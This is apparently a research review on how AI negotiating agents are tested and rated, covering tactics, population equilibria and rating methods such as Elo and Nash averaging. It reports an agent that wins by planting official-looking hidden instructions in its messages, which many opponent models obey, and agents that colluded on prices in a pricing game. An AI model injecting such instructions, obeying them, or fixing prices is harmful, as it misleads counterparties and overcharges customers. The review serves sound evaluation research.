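Vaccaro and colleagues argue that this tactic wouldn't succeed against people. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article for MIT's business school, Walsh explains that people would probably recognise the request as inappropriate. This is the most convincing of the untested predictions, since it is hard to imagine a person writing out their best and final offer in response to an official-looking order in the other side's message.

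The competition also scored how opponents felt about the negotiation, and Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on that measure, so it didn't win overall. It would have ranked near the top in an arena that scored only price.

### Warmth, toughness and preparation

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called The Art of the Deal, which was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim much value. Many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best against machines.

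Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and pushing for one's own interests). An agent could be high on both. Across all negotiations, warm agents earned more than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals, and a failed price negotiation scored zero. But among the multi-issue negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often.

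These results don't fit the prediction that greed and pressure work against models because models give way. But the opponents differed from ordinary assistants. People trying to win a competition had written the opponents' prompts, and the organisers had told every agent what it could get elsewhere, which made walking away easier. The pattern is also only a correlation, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

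Warmth probably works on people too, since research on human negotiation also links it to trust and agreement. But no people negotiated with these agents. The researchers did compare the models' ratings of their opponents with human ratings. The correlation was 0.58, which means one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

Before negotiating, the overall winner, NegoMate, wrote hidden notes on its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. It earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations, and its opponents gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent.

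Vaccaro and colleagues describe both NegoMate's method and Inject+Voss's as specific to AI, but in different senses. NegoMate prepared equally carefully for nearly 400 negotiations, which people rarely manage. Such preparation should help against anyone. GPT-5's planning prompts, for instance, didn't hurt it against business-school students. Inject+Voss's method probably works only on models, and only that kind of advantage would make a score misleading.

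### Shows of emotion

In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 player either to act desperate or to be sly and humiliate its opponent, and left the other GPT-4 player with its ordinary prompt. Acting desperate raised the player's payoff by about 20%.

Begging could easily backfire with people. In one example, a buyer pleaded that it badly needed the object but had very little money. A kind seller might lower the price, but a tough one would notice that the buyer needed the object too much to walk away. Like the tough seller, Liu's script concedes less to an agent that sounds eager.

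Insults were riskier. In the multi-turn ultimatum game, the insulting player came out ahead in 82% of the games that had a winner, but more games ended with nothing for either side, so its average payoff was about $49, much the same as without the insults. Bianchi and colleagues point out that research on people also finds anger profitable but very risky. So far, insults seem to have similar effects on models and people.

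*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) found the same trade-off. Angry model buyers got the largest concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers got smaller concessions and closed the most deals. An arena that averaged prices only over completed deals would make anger look much more effective than it is.

Models also differ in which emotions influence them. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, assigned model buyers a fixed emotion and had them bargain with three model sellers. GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, DeepSeek-V3.1 was more susceptible to sadness and fear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any of them. An agent that always acts angry would therefore score differently depending on which seller the tester chose.

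### How a fixed opponent selects for these tactics

An agent can end up exploiting a model's quirks without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer tests two prompts for a negotiating agent against a seller played by a language model. The first raises the agent's share by 6 points against any seller, human or model. The second raises it by 10 points against this seller, because of a quirk of the model, but lowers it by 5 points against people. A developer who sees only the test results will choose the second prompt, even though it makes the agent worse at its real job of negotiating with people.

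The more options the developer tries, the more likely one of them is to exploit a quirk of the model opponent. An automated search can try far more options than a person would.

The main experiment in *EvoEmo* is a clear example of such a search. Its buyers change emotion during the negotiation. A table gives the probability of moving from each of seven emotions to each of the others, and before every message the buyer's prompt tells it which emotion to feel. The search works like breeding:

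1. It starts with a set of buyers that have random sequences of emotions.
2. Each buyer negotiates with a model seller. Its reward is higher for a lower price and a quicker deal, and zero if there is no deal.
3. The search favours the buyers with the highest rewards, mixes their sequences, makes some random changes, and repeats the process with the new buyers.

The results improved quickly and then levelled off:

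| Rounds of evolution | Buyer's savings | Negotiations ending in a deal | Length in dialogue rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

The evolved sequences worked even on Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which no fixed emotion had worked. But Long and colleagues tested the evolved buyers on the same sellers used in the search, so the results can't show whether the buyers learned to bargain better in general or learned what makes those three models lower their prices. No people took part, and a person might find it odd when a buyer switches from disgust to happiness and then to fear.

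Gains from prompting methods can also depend on the model opponent. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* proposes a prompt that tells the buyer how its deal will be scored and asks it to estimate the seller's costs. With this prompt, GPT-4o's score in single-product negotiations rose from 1.12 to 1.61, and every buyer in the comparison faced the same Gemini 1.5 Pro seller. Estimating a seller's costs ought to help against people too, but some of the gain could be specific to that model.

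In the MIT competition, entrants practised on the sale of a lamp, and the organisers then tested their agents on tasks the entrants hadn't seen, so a prompt full of tips about lamps wouldn't have done well. But every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, both in practice and in the final, so a prompt that exploited a weakness of that model would have worked in every task and against every opponent.

Testing an agent against a model it hasn't faced before, or training it against several, would remove tricks that work on only one model but not those that work on most models. All 17 models in Liu's study, from seven developers, followed hidden instructions at least some of the time. An agent that used such instructions could beat many unfamiliar models and still fail against people.

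Testing with people is therefore necessary, but the human sample needn't be large. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a method from other research that combines a modest number of human observations with many model predictions. It treats the predictions as possibly informative, not as a replacement for human data, so the human results can correct the models' errors. To test a bargaining tactic, a researcher would randomly switch it on or off against both kinds of opponent, keep the task the same, and check whether the gain against models also appears with people.

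## What do populations of similar models settle into?

An agent that exploits a quirk of one model will do even better in an arena where most opponents share that quirk. The opponents may never exploit it themselves because they all play similarly, so their negotiations with each other can go smoothly for a long time without showing how they would do against an outsider.

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could earn more by changing only its own strategy. A population is *stable against a newcomer* if a few agents who joined it and played differently would earn less than its existing members.

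### A demand game over 100

The Nash demand game from Affonso's study illustrates both ideas. Two players each demand a share of 100, and they get what they asked for if their demands add up to no more than 100. Otherwise, both get nothing.

If everyone demands 50, a newcomer who demands 60 earns nothing, and one who demands 40 earns only 40. Nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium that is stable against newcomers.

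If everyone demands 40, every pair reaches a deal, each player earns 40, and 20 goes unclaimed. A newcomer who demands 60 would also reach a deal every time but earn 60, so the population is not in equilibrium.

| Everyone else demands | Each of them earns | Newcomer's best demand | Newcomer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | Any | 0 |

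The last row is an equilibrium too, since no single player can do better. But it isn't stable, because newcomers who demand 50 would earn 50 whenever they met each other.

Greedy newcomers lose their advantage as they become common. If a fraction q of the population demands 40 and the rest demand 60, the greedy players earn 60q on average. When they make up a third of the population, they earn 60 × 2/3 = 40, the same as the modest players. The greedy agent's score has fallen from 60 to 40 although its strategy hasn't changed.

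If people all demanded 50, an agent that demands 60 would earn nothing from them, so the 60 points it earns against a population that demands 40 would be entirely inflated. Such a population is plausible, since Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% in Affonso's study.

Players who learn from their results would probably discover that they could ask for more. Copies of a language model in a tournament usually don't learn between games, so they could go on demanding 40 indefinitely, even though this would not be an equilibrium.

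### Paying to prevent a disaster that can't happen

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports habits like this in groups of identical models. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps the units they didn't put in. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability p.

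An equal share of the target is 20 units. A player who pays it keeps 20 for certain, as long as the others pay too. A player who pays nothing instead causes the group to miss the target, and keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if

20 ≥ 40(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 50%. Below that, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, which is also best for the group. At a risk of 10%, players who pay nothing keep 36 units on average, while players who all pay their share keep 20. Above 50%, there are equilibria in which the group pays exactly 120, but nobody paying is still an equilibrium, and it is the worst one.

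Huynh and colleagues tested five models at 11 levels of risk from 0% to 100%:

| Model | Units paid per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

The best possible average was 25.5. Four of the five models paid when there was no risk, so their payments only lowered their own earnings.

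At risks between 0% and 50%, groups that paid their equal share earned less than they would have in the only equilibrium. A very cautious player might still prefer a guaranteed 20 to a gamble worth 36 on average, but caution can't explain paying at zero risk. At some risk levels above 50%, most Qwen and Grok groups also earned less than if nobody had paid.

Those two models failed for opposite reasons. Grok kept contributing long after the pool had reached the target. Qwen's players usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool about 12 units short.

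The prompt may partly explain these payments. Its wording was that the group "must" reach the target, and it didn't include the players' own goal. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the moral wording with neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Haiku's payment at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok still paid 36.7. But Haiku and Gemini still paid about 20 at a risk of 10%, and only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

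Lack of understanding doesn't fully explain the habit either. When asked separately, Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy would earn more at each level of risk, but their payments hardly changed.

### The same game with people

Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in 2008 with human players. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each person started with €40, and a group that reached the target also paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. People who cared about the climate therefore had an extra reason to pay.

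About half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. Haiku, Gemini and Grok groups almost always reached it, whatever the risk. Their routine success at low risk is the clearest case here of models settling into behavior that no human group showed. But the human and model results come from separate experiments with different incentives and instructions. Milinski and colleagues also didn't test zero risk, so it is only an inference that people wouldn't pay in that case.

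Qwen often pays nearly enough and then misses, and people do this too. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012), most of the human groups fell short by a small margin. The reasons may differ, though, because Qwen skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't.

### What one different player can do

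When the risk is above 50%, a group of Gemini players who each pay 20 is in equilibrium, so a newcomer trying to earn more should pay its share too. But Qwen doesn't respond to that incentive, and the equilibrium doesn't necessarily protect a group from such a player. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen player with five Gemini players, only 11 of 30 groups reached the target, whereas all-Gemini groups always did.

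Groups of Haiku or Grok players could absorb a missing payment because they tended to pay more than their share. Other models exploited this overpayment. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when its five partners were all Grok.

Whether a free-riding newcomer spreads also depends on how its success is measured. Within any one game, whoever pays less ends up ahead of the other players, even if the whole group loses money. Huynh and colleagues used the results to simulate agents that copy higher earners. When the population was a single group of six, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, Gemini did best at 50% and 90% risk, presumably because many Gemini players were in successful groups without Qwen.

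*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a theoretical example that a population can also be exploitable without anyone making a mistake. Two AI providers advise people who meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. The large provider advises 90% of the people and the small one 10%. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player loses nothing and the other loses 5.

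The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so it does best to have them all cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet people who cooperate, so it does best to have them all betray. The average losses are

large provider: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3

small provider: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

This is an equilibrium, even though the small provider exploits the large one, because the large provider's clients would each lose 4 if it told them to betray too. The example assumes that each provider chooses its advice to benefit all its clients together, which Shaki and colleagues don't believe today's providers typically do.

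### The same average can hide different players

A group of language models can match people's average behaviour even when the individual models behave quite differently from people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with models as the players. Each player was in a network of about 600 and chose in every round whether to cooperate with all of its neighbours or betray them all.

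They tried nine openly available models, which cooperated at very different rates, and used the closest match to the human data, Llama 4, for most of the analysis. As with people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The table shows how often the players cooperated on average, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
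| Equal numbers of neighbours, fixed | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Unequal numbers of neighbours, fixed | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
| Equal numbers, reshuffled each round | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Unequal numbers, reshuffled each round | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The averages for people and copies of Llama 4 are fairly close, but this is less impressive because the researchers chose Llama 4 as the best of nine models. In three of the four networks, the people varied at least twice as much as the copies. The copies also reacted differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random made some results more human-like but didn't correct those reactions.

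The demand game shows how this could distort scores. Suppose every model demands 50, while half of the people demand 30 and half demand 70. Both groups demand 50 on average, but they reward different agents:

| Agent demands | Earns against models | Earns against people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 0 | 35 |

The agent that demands 50 wins easily against models but comes last against people. The greedy agent's score against models is too low.

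Copies of the same model can make the same choices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which hurt them all.

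But some of this uniformity comes from giving every copy the same instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained over a used car. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so they had a $4,000 surplus to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus based on how much surplus their agents won. Other people negotiated the same sale in person.

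The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators. Many agents split the surplus evenly, and many others got nothing, probably because they failed to reach a deal. The wording of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and the personal characteristics of the people who wrote them explained about 17%. Better models made little difference.

Different instructions can therefore restore variety to a population of similar models, though not necessarily the variety found among people. The instruction writers' gender and personality sometimes had the opposite effect on the agents' results from the one they have in human negotiations. Profiles based on survey data may also help. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), models with such profiles offered 41% on average in the ultimatum game and often refused low offers,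 much as people do.

### How model populations form conventions

Some habits are true equilibria from the start. If everyone in a country drives on the left, nobody gains by driving on the right. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of models form such conventions.

In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five games and didn't know it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth, the much weaker Llama 2, took longer.

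Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 51% of the time in their first game, which is within the range of chance. By their third game they picked it 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to the same run of successes and failures depending on the letter. Small differences like this grew as agents copied what had worked, and testing one agent on its own wouldn't have revealed the resulting bias.

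Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always picked the other letter. Just one of these in a group of 48 could overturn one convention among Llama 3 agents, although under the payoffs an agreed letter should be safe from a lone newcomer, who would lose 50 points every time. Llama 2 agents kept one of their conventions until 67% of the group opposed it. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned agreement on Q without outside pressure. An equilibrium may not last if the players don't reliably choose the highest-scoring option.

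In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%. Ashery and colleagues conclude that models and people form and change conventions in broadly similar ways, but that the bias towards particular letters may be specific to models. They call for tests of whether people show it too.

Models can also reach agreement when nothing is at stake. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. For nearly all the models, this formula described the choices well:

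probability of choosing A = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents who hold opinion A minus the share who hold B, and β measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If 60% of the group holds A, m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 1 chooses A about 60% of the time, and one with a β of 3.75 about 82% of the time.

Larger groups need a higher β to agree quickly, roughly 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β also tends to fall as groups grow, so most models have a limit on how large a group can be and still agree quickly. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest group tested.

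The claim that this is beyond human scale comes from a comparison, not an experiment. De Marzo and colleagues compared the models with Dunbar's number, an estimate from anthropology of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that this number is disputed, and that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw a list of choices.

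*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the results of simulations like these follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter sets. That reasonably explains why Ashery and colleagues' agents agreed on a letter, since the game rewarded agreement. It doesn't explain which letter won, why one model's conventions were so much easier to overturn than another's, or why models contributed to a pool that protected nothing.

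### When models demand too much

Model populations don't always settle into accommodating deals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models more information sometimes made them bargain so hard that they lost the deal.

In their auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time and couldn't revise it. The highest bid was matched with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one condition, the agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked. In the other, they knew the exact figures. The table shows how much of the possible surplus they achieved:

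| Model | Knows rankings | Knows exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5's pairs were matched well enough to capture over 99% of the surplus if they had all traded, but some pairs didn't agree on a price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40. If both know this, the seller might ask for 75 and the buyer might bid 45. Each is trying to take 35 of a surplus of 40, so they don't trade and both get nothing.

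This is the demand game with demands that are too high. It isn't an equilibrium either, because the seller could have asked for 45 and earned 5. Here, a newcomer would profit by demanding less.

The effect also appeared when different models played each other. Erdogan and colleagues paired four models in all six combinations, and every pair did 5 to 15 percentage points worse in the auctions when it had the exact figures. So the lost trades probably weren't just a side effect of models playing against copies of themselves.

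However, some of the same models conceded almost everything in another of the study's games. When a buyer and a seller bargained over a single price, the player who opened also made the final offer, which the other could only accept or refuse. With six messages and exact information, Grok 4.7 always reached a deal, and sellers who opened took 98.7% of the surplus. With two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals when they opened and 0.4% when they responded.

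In the textbook equilibrium, agents accept offers of almost nothing in the last round, which is why the greediest agent could win the earlier ultimatum example. So even when a population is in a true equilibrium, a greedy agent can score higher against it than it could against people.

Several of these models agreed to less extreme splits when they could exchange more messages. Claude Opus 5.5's results with exact information would correspond to a split of about 94–6 with two messages and 64–36 with six, if all its deals had been alike.

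The effect of information also varied by model. When two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, exact information lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, exact information helped nine of the ten models, probably because good trades were harder to find. This variation fits the mismatch view best and counts against the idea that all assistant models settle into quick, generous compromises. However, Erdogan and colleagues had no human players, so the study can't show whether people would have lost fewer trades.

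Models can also keep prices high by cooperating. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold the same product, at the same cost to each. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's public prices to the penny when they didn't. An agent that had to buy from these sellers would overpay, and its score would understate its bargaining skill. But a seller that undercut them could win most of the customers until the others responded.

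### Where people settle

Whether model populations behave like human ones can depend on the experiment, even among market studies. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market design known for producing price bubbles and crashes when people trade. Models mostly kept the price close to the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's do. Teo lists another market study in which models' behaviour varied less than people's. But in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), model traders pushed the price above the asset's true value in the early rounds and then let it fall back, as people often do.

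The most direct comparison comes from a language game in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026). Chen, Liu and colleagues asked groups to agree on how to describe an abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, players described it separately, then saw a random partner's description and how similar it was to their own. The share of AI agents ranged from 0% to 75% across groups.

Agreement was slightly stronger than in all-human groups when 12.5% of the players were agents, much weaker when a third or half were, and strong again at 75%. Groups with few agents agreed on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and 80% of their descriptions compared the shape to something familiar. Groups with 75% agents instead agreed on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and only 5% of their descriptions made such comparisons.

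This is evidence that groups dominated by models can settle into behavior that mostly human groups don't. It covers one kind of task and mainly one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and no group consisted entirely of agents. None of the bargaining studies here compares settled populations of people and models in the same way, so any claim that people never reach the models' bargaining habits is still an inference.

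Once a third of the players in these groups were agents, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs. If bargaining works the same way, people who often negotiate with models may pick up some of the models' habits, and a human baseline from a few years ago would no longer describe them.

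## How much does a rating depend on who is in the opponent pool?

In the demand game, the greedy agent's average fell from 60 to 40 as more greedy agents joined the population, even though its own strategy hadn't changed. Published arena ratings can also change when the opponent pool changes. The size of the change depends on how the arena calculates ratings and which opponents it includes.

### From results to ratings

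Many arenas use *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. Each player has one number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the chance that one beats the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's rating minus B's. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser:

change in A's rating = K × (result − expected result)

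The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings change. If K is 32, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points to a player's rating, while beating an opponent rated 400 points lower adds 3.

The *Bradley-Terry model* relates ratings to chances of winning in the same way, but it uses all the results at once and finds the ratings that make them most probable, so the order of the games doesn't matter.

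Counting only wins wastes much of the information in a negotiation, because taking 55% of the surplus and taking 95% would both count as one win. For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues therefore adapted the Bradley-Terry model to surplus shares. If m is the share that side 1 can expect, they assume that

ln(m ÷ (1 − m)) = skill of side 1 − skill of side 2 + speaking-order effect + role effect

The left-hand side is the *logit*, or log-odds, of the share. It is 0 for an even split and positive when side 1 gets more than half.

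In the negotiation over a contractor's price, for example, GPT-5's skill without the planning prompts was 0.46 and ERNIE 4.5's was −0.55, a gap of 1.01, which corresponds to an expected share of 73% for GPT-5. But playing the stronger role added 0.48 and speaking second added 0.16, while the weaker role and speaking first subtracted the same amounts. GPT-5's expected share therefore ranged from 59% to 84%, depending on its role and who spoke first.

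Accounting for order and role effects makes the predictions more accurate. On negotiations held back for testing, the full model's predictions differed from the real share by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 15.9 points without those effects and 16.9 points for Elo.

Each term in the formula describes either a single agent or the set-up, not a particular pairing of agents, so the formula can't represent an agent that does well only against pliable opponents.

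### A pool with one pliable model, or four

Suppose agent A is very good at exploiting soft opponents, agent B is solid against everyone, and S is a pliable model. "Beating" an opponent means taking more than half of the surplus. A beats S 90% of the time, B beats S 60% of the time, and B beats A 60% of the time. Every pair plays equally often, and the last two columns come from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these results:

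| Copies of S in the pool | A's average | B's average | A's lead over B in Elo points | Predicted chance that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | −70 | 40% |
| One | 65% | 60% | +25 | 54% |
| Four | 80% | 60% | +144 | 70% |

The true chance that A beats B is 40% in every row. B beats both A and S, so there is no rock-paper-scissors cycle, yet one copy of S, the pliable model, is enough to put A in first place. Each extra copy of S widens A's lead.

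Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that a related problem affects Elo whenever a single number per player doesn't fit the results. The fit can be tested with the log-odds of winning, which are 2.20 for A against S and 0.41 for B against S. If skill were a single number, A's log-odds against B would be the difference, 1.79, and A would beat B 86% of the time.

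Hamilton and colleagues show that when the log-odds don't add up like this, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings, even with the same players and win rates. If A and B play only S, A finishes 311 points ahead of B. If A plays both B and S but B plays only A, B finishes 70 points ahead of A.

PieArena avoids the scheduling problem because every model meets every other model equally often in each role. But a rating can still depend on the choice of opponents, as it did in the table, where the schedule was also balanced.

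### How much real ratings move

The effect may be small in practice. *SocialGym* (2026), which tests language models in multi-agent games, re-estimated each model's rating using only its results against the top three, middle four or bottom three models on the leaderboard. The ratings changed by 8 Elo points on average, equivalent to about one percentage point of win rate in an even match. In 21 of 25 comparisons with stronger, similar or weaker opponents, a model's win rate was within 2 percentage points of the prediction.

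This is good evidence that those ratings don't depend much on how strong the opponents are. It is weaker evidence about the effect of pliability, because a strong model can still be pliable, and a weakness that all the models share would affect every group of opponents.

PieArena's rankings are less stable when the tasks change. Without the planning prompts, leaving out the contractor negotiation moves Claude Opus 4.5 from eighth of 13 to first and GPT-5 from first to fourth, though the margins of error overlap, so the exact places are uncertain. Although this changes the tasks rather than the opponents, it shows the same limitation of using one number to rate an agent whose skill varies with the situation.

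Some weaknesses appear only against particular opponents. In the round robin that Bergemann and colleagues published in April 2026, each of five models played buyer and seller against every model. They point out that this design, unlike a test with a single opponent, can show which models lead their opponents to accept losses. If an arena left out such a model, the others would look more disciplined than they are.

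Results in that tournament also depended on the prices of the items. Weaker models did well only on expensive items, where a wide bargaining range left room for mistakes, while the strongest models took a similar share at every price level. A test with mostly expensive items would therefore overstate how well the weaker models negotiate.

A more basic problem in small arenas is that models play few matches and face different opponents. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between pairs of models, each model had played only 3 to 15 matches against an uneven mix of opponents, so according to the paper, their average points aren't directly comparable. Adjusting for the opponents with a Bradley-Terry model barely changed the order, but the margins of error were too wide to tell which of the leading models was better.

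### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed *Nash averaging* as a rating method that weak or redundant agents can't bias. It treats the results as a game in which two imaginary players each pick an agent from the pool. The payoff is the log-odds that one player's agent beats the other's. In the example, the payoffs to the player who picks the row are:

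| | Against A | Against B | Against S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.41 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| S | −2.20 | −0.41 | 0 |

The method finds the Nash equilibrium of this game and rates each agent by its average payoff against the equilibrium choice. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the choices most evenly. Here the only equilibrium is for both players to pick B, because any other pick loses to B on average. B is therefore rated 0, and A and S are both rated −0.41. Adding four or forty more copies of S would only duplicate its row and column, so both players would still pick B.

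Nash averaging solves the problem of copies, but it ignores A's 90% record against S. A ties with S because both lose to B 60% of the time. If a company's real suppliers bargain like S, A is the best of the three agents for the job, yet Nash averaging ranks it joint last.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful property of rating methods called *clone invariance*. When an exact copy of an agent joins the pool, the copy gets the same rating as the original, and every other rating stays the same. Simple averages and Elo don't have this property.

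Nash averaging produces ratings that don't change when copies of an opponent are added to the pool, but it works only when two players have exactly opposed interests. Scores based on each player's share of the surplus meet that condition, but dollar gains don't when a deal covers several issues.

Deviation ratings extend the idea to any number of players and any payoffs. Imagine a referee who draws one agent for each seat at the table from a list of probabilities over combinations. The list is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no seat could do better on average by committing in advance to one particular agent. An agent's rating is then

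average of (payoff with this agent in the seat − payoff with the agent that the referee drew)

This can't be above zero, because otherwise the seat would want to commit to that agent. Many lists may qualify, so the method looks for the strictest one:

1. It finds the probabilities that make the largest gain from switching as small as possible.
2. It fixes the ratings of the agents at that limit.
3. It repeats the search for the remaining agents until all of them have a rating.

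In the example, this gives the same ratings as Nash averaging.

Marris and colleagues show the benefit of deviation ratings in a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs. A simple average ranked rock first when the population was spread evenly over the strategies, but scissors first when most of the population played close to paper. Deviation ratings scored all three strategies equally in both cases.

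The rating method can also affect what developers build. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models came to specialise in the skills that the test prompts covered most when they were rated by Elo, but kept a wider range of skills under equilibrium ratings. By the same logic, an Elo arena full of pliable opponents would reward developers for building models that are better at exploiting pliability.

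### What reweighting can't do

Clone invariance only covers exact copies, and two models from the same developer are usually similar rather than identical. Liu, Gemp and colleagues try to handle this with a measure of variety that treats similar entries as partly redundant, but someone still has to decide how similar entries must be to count as partly redundant.

Ignoring repetition can also throw away information. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) calls the corresponding property for tasks "highly constraining" and finds that it can produce counter-intuitive results. If 80% of the people an agent will meet bargain in the same way, the rating should reflect how common they are. An arena needs to ignore repetition that comes from how it collected its opponents but keep repetition that reflects the people the agent will face, and no formula can tell the two apart from the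 results alone.

The most serious limit of reweighting is that it can't account for opponents missing from the pool. Any weighted average of A's results against A, B and S lies between 40% and 90%, so if A would beat only 20% of people, no choice of weights could produce that figure.

PieArena may be a real example. In its job negotiation, GPT-5 took a smaller share from students than its implied share against any of the other 12 models, so no weighting of those models could reproduce the student result. (The gap between the students and the toughest model could be chance, though.)

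### Who gets into the pool

An arena can also reduce pliability by refusing to admit the softest models. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 chat models and ended with 13:

| Requirement | Models left |
|---|---|
| None | 326 |
| Responds reliably to requests | 232 |
| Walks away six times out of six when no deal is possible | 149 |
| Reaches a valid deal that benefits both sides six times out of six | 20 |
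| Final pool, after practical checks, removal of near-duplicates and addition of new models | 13 |

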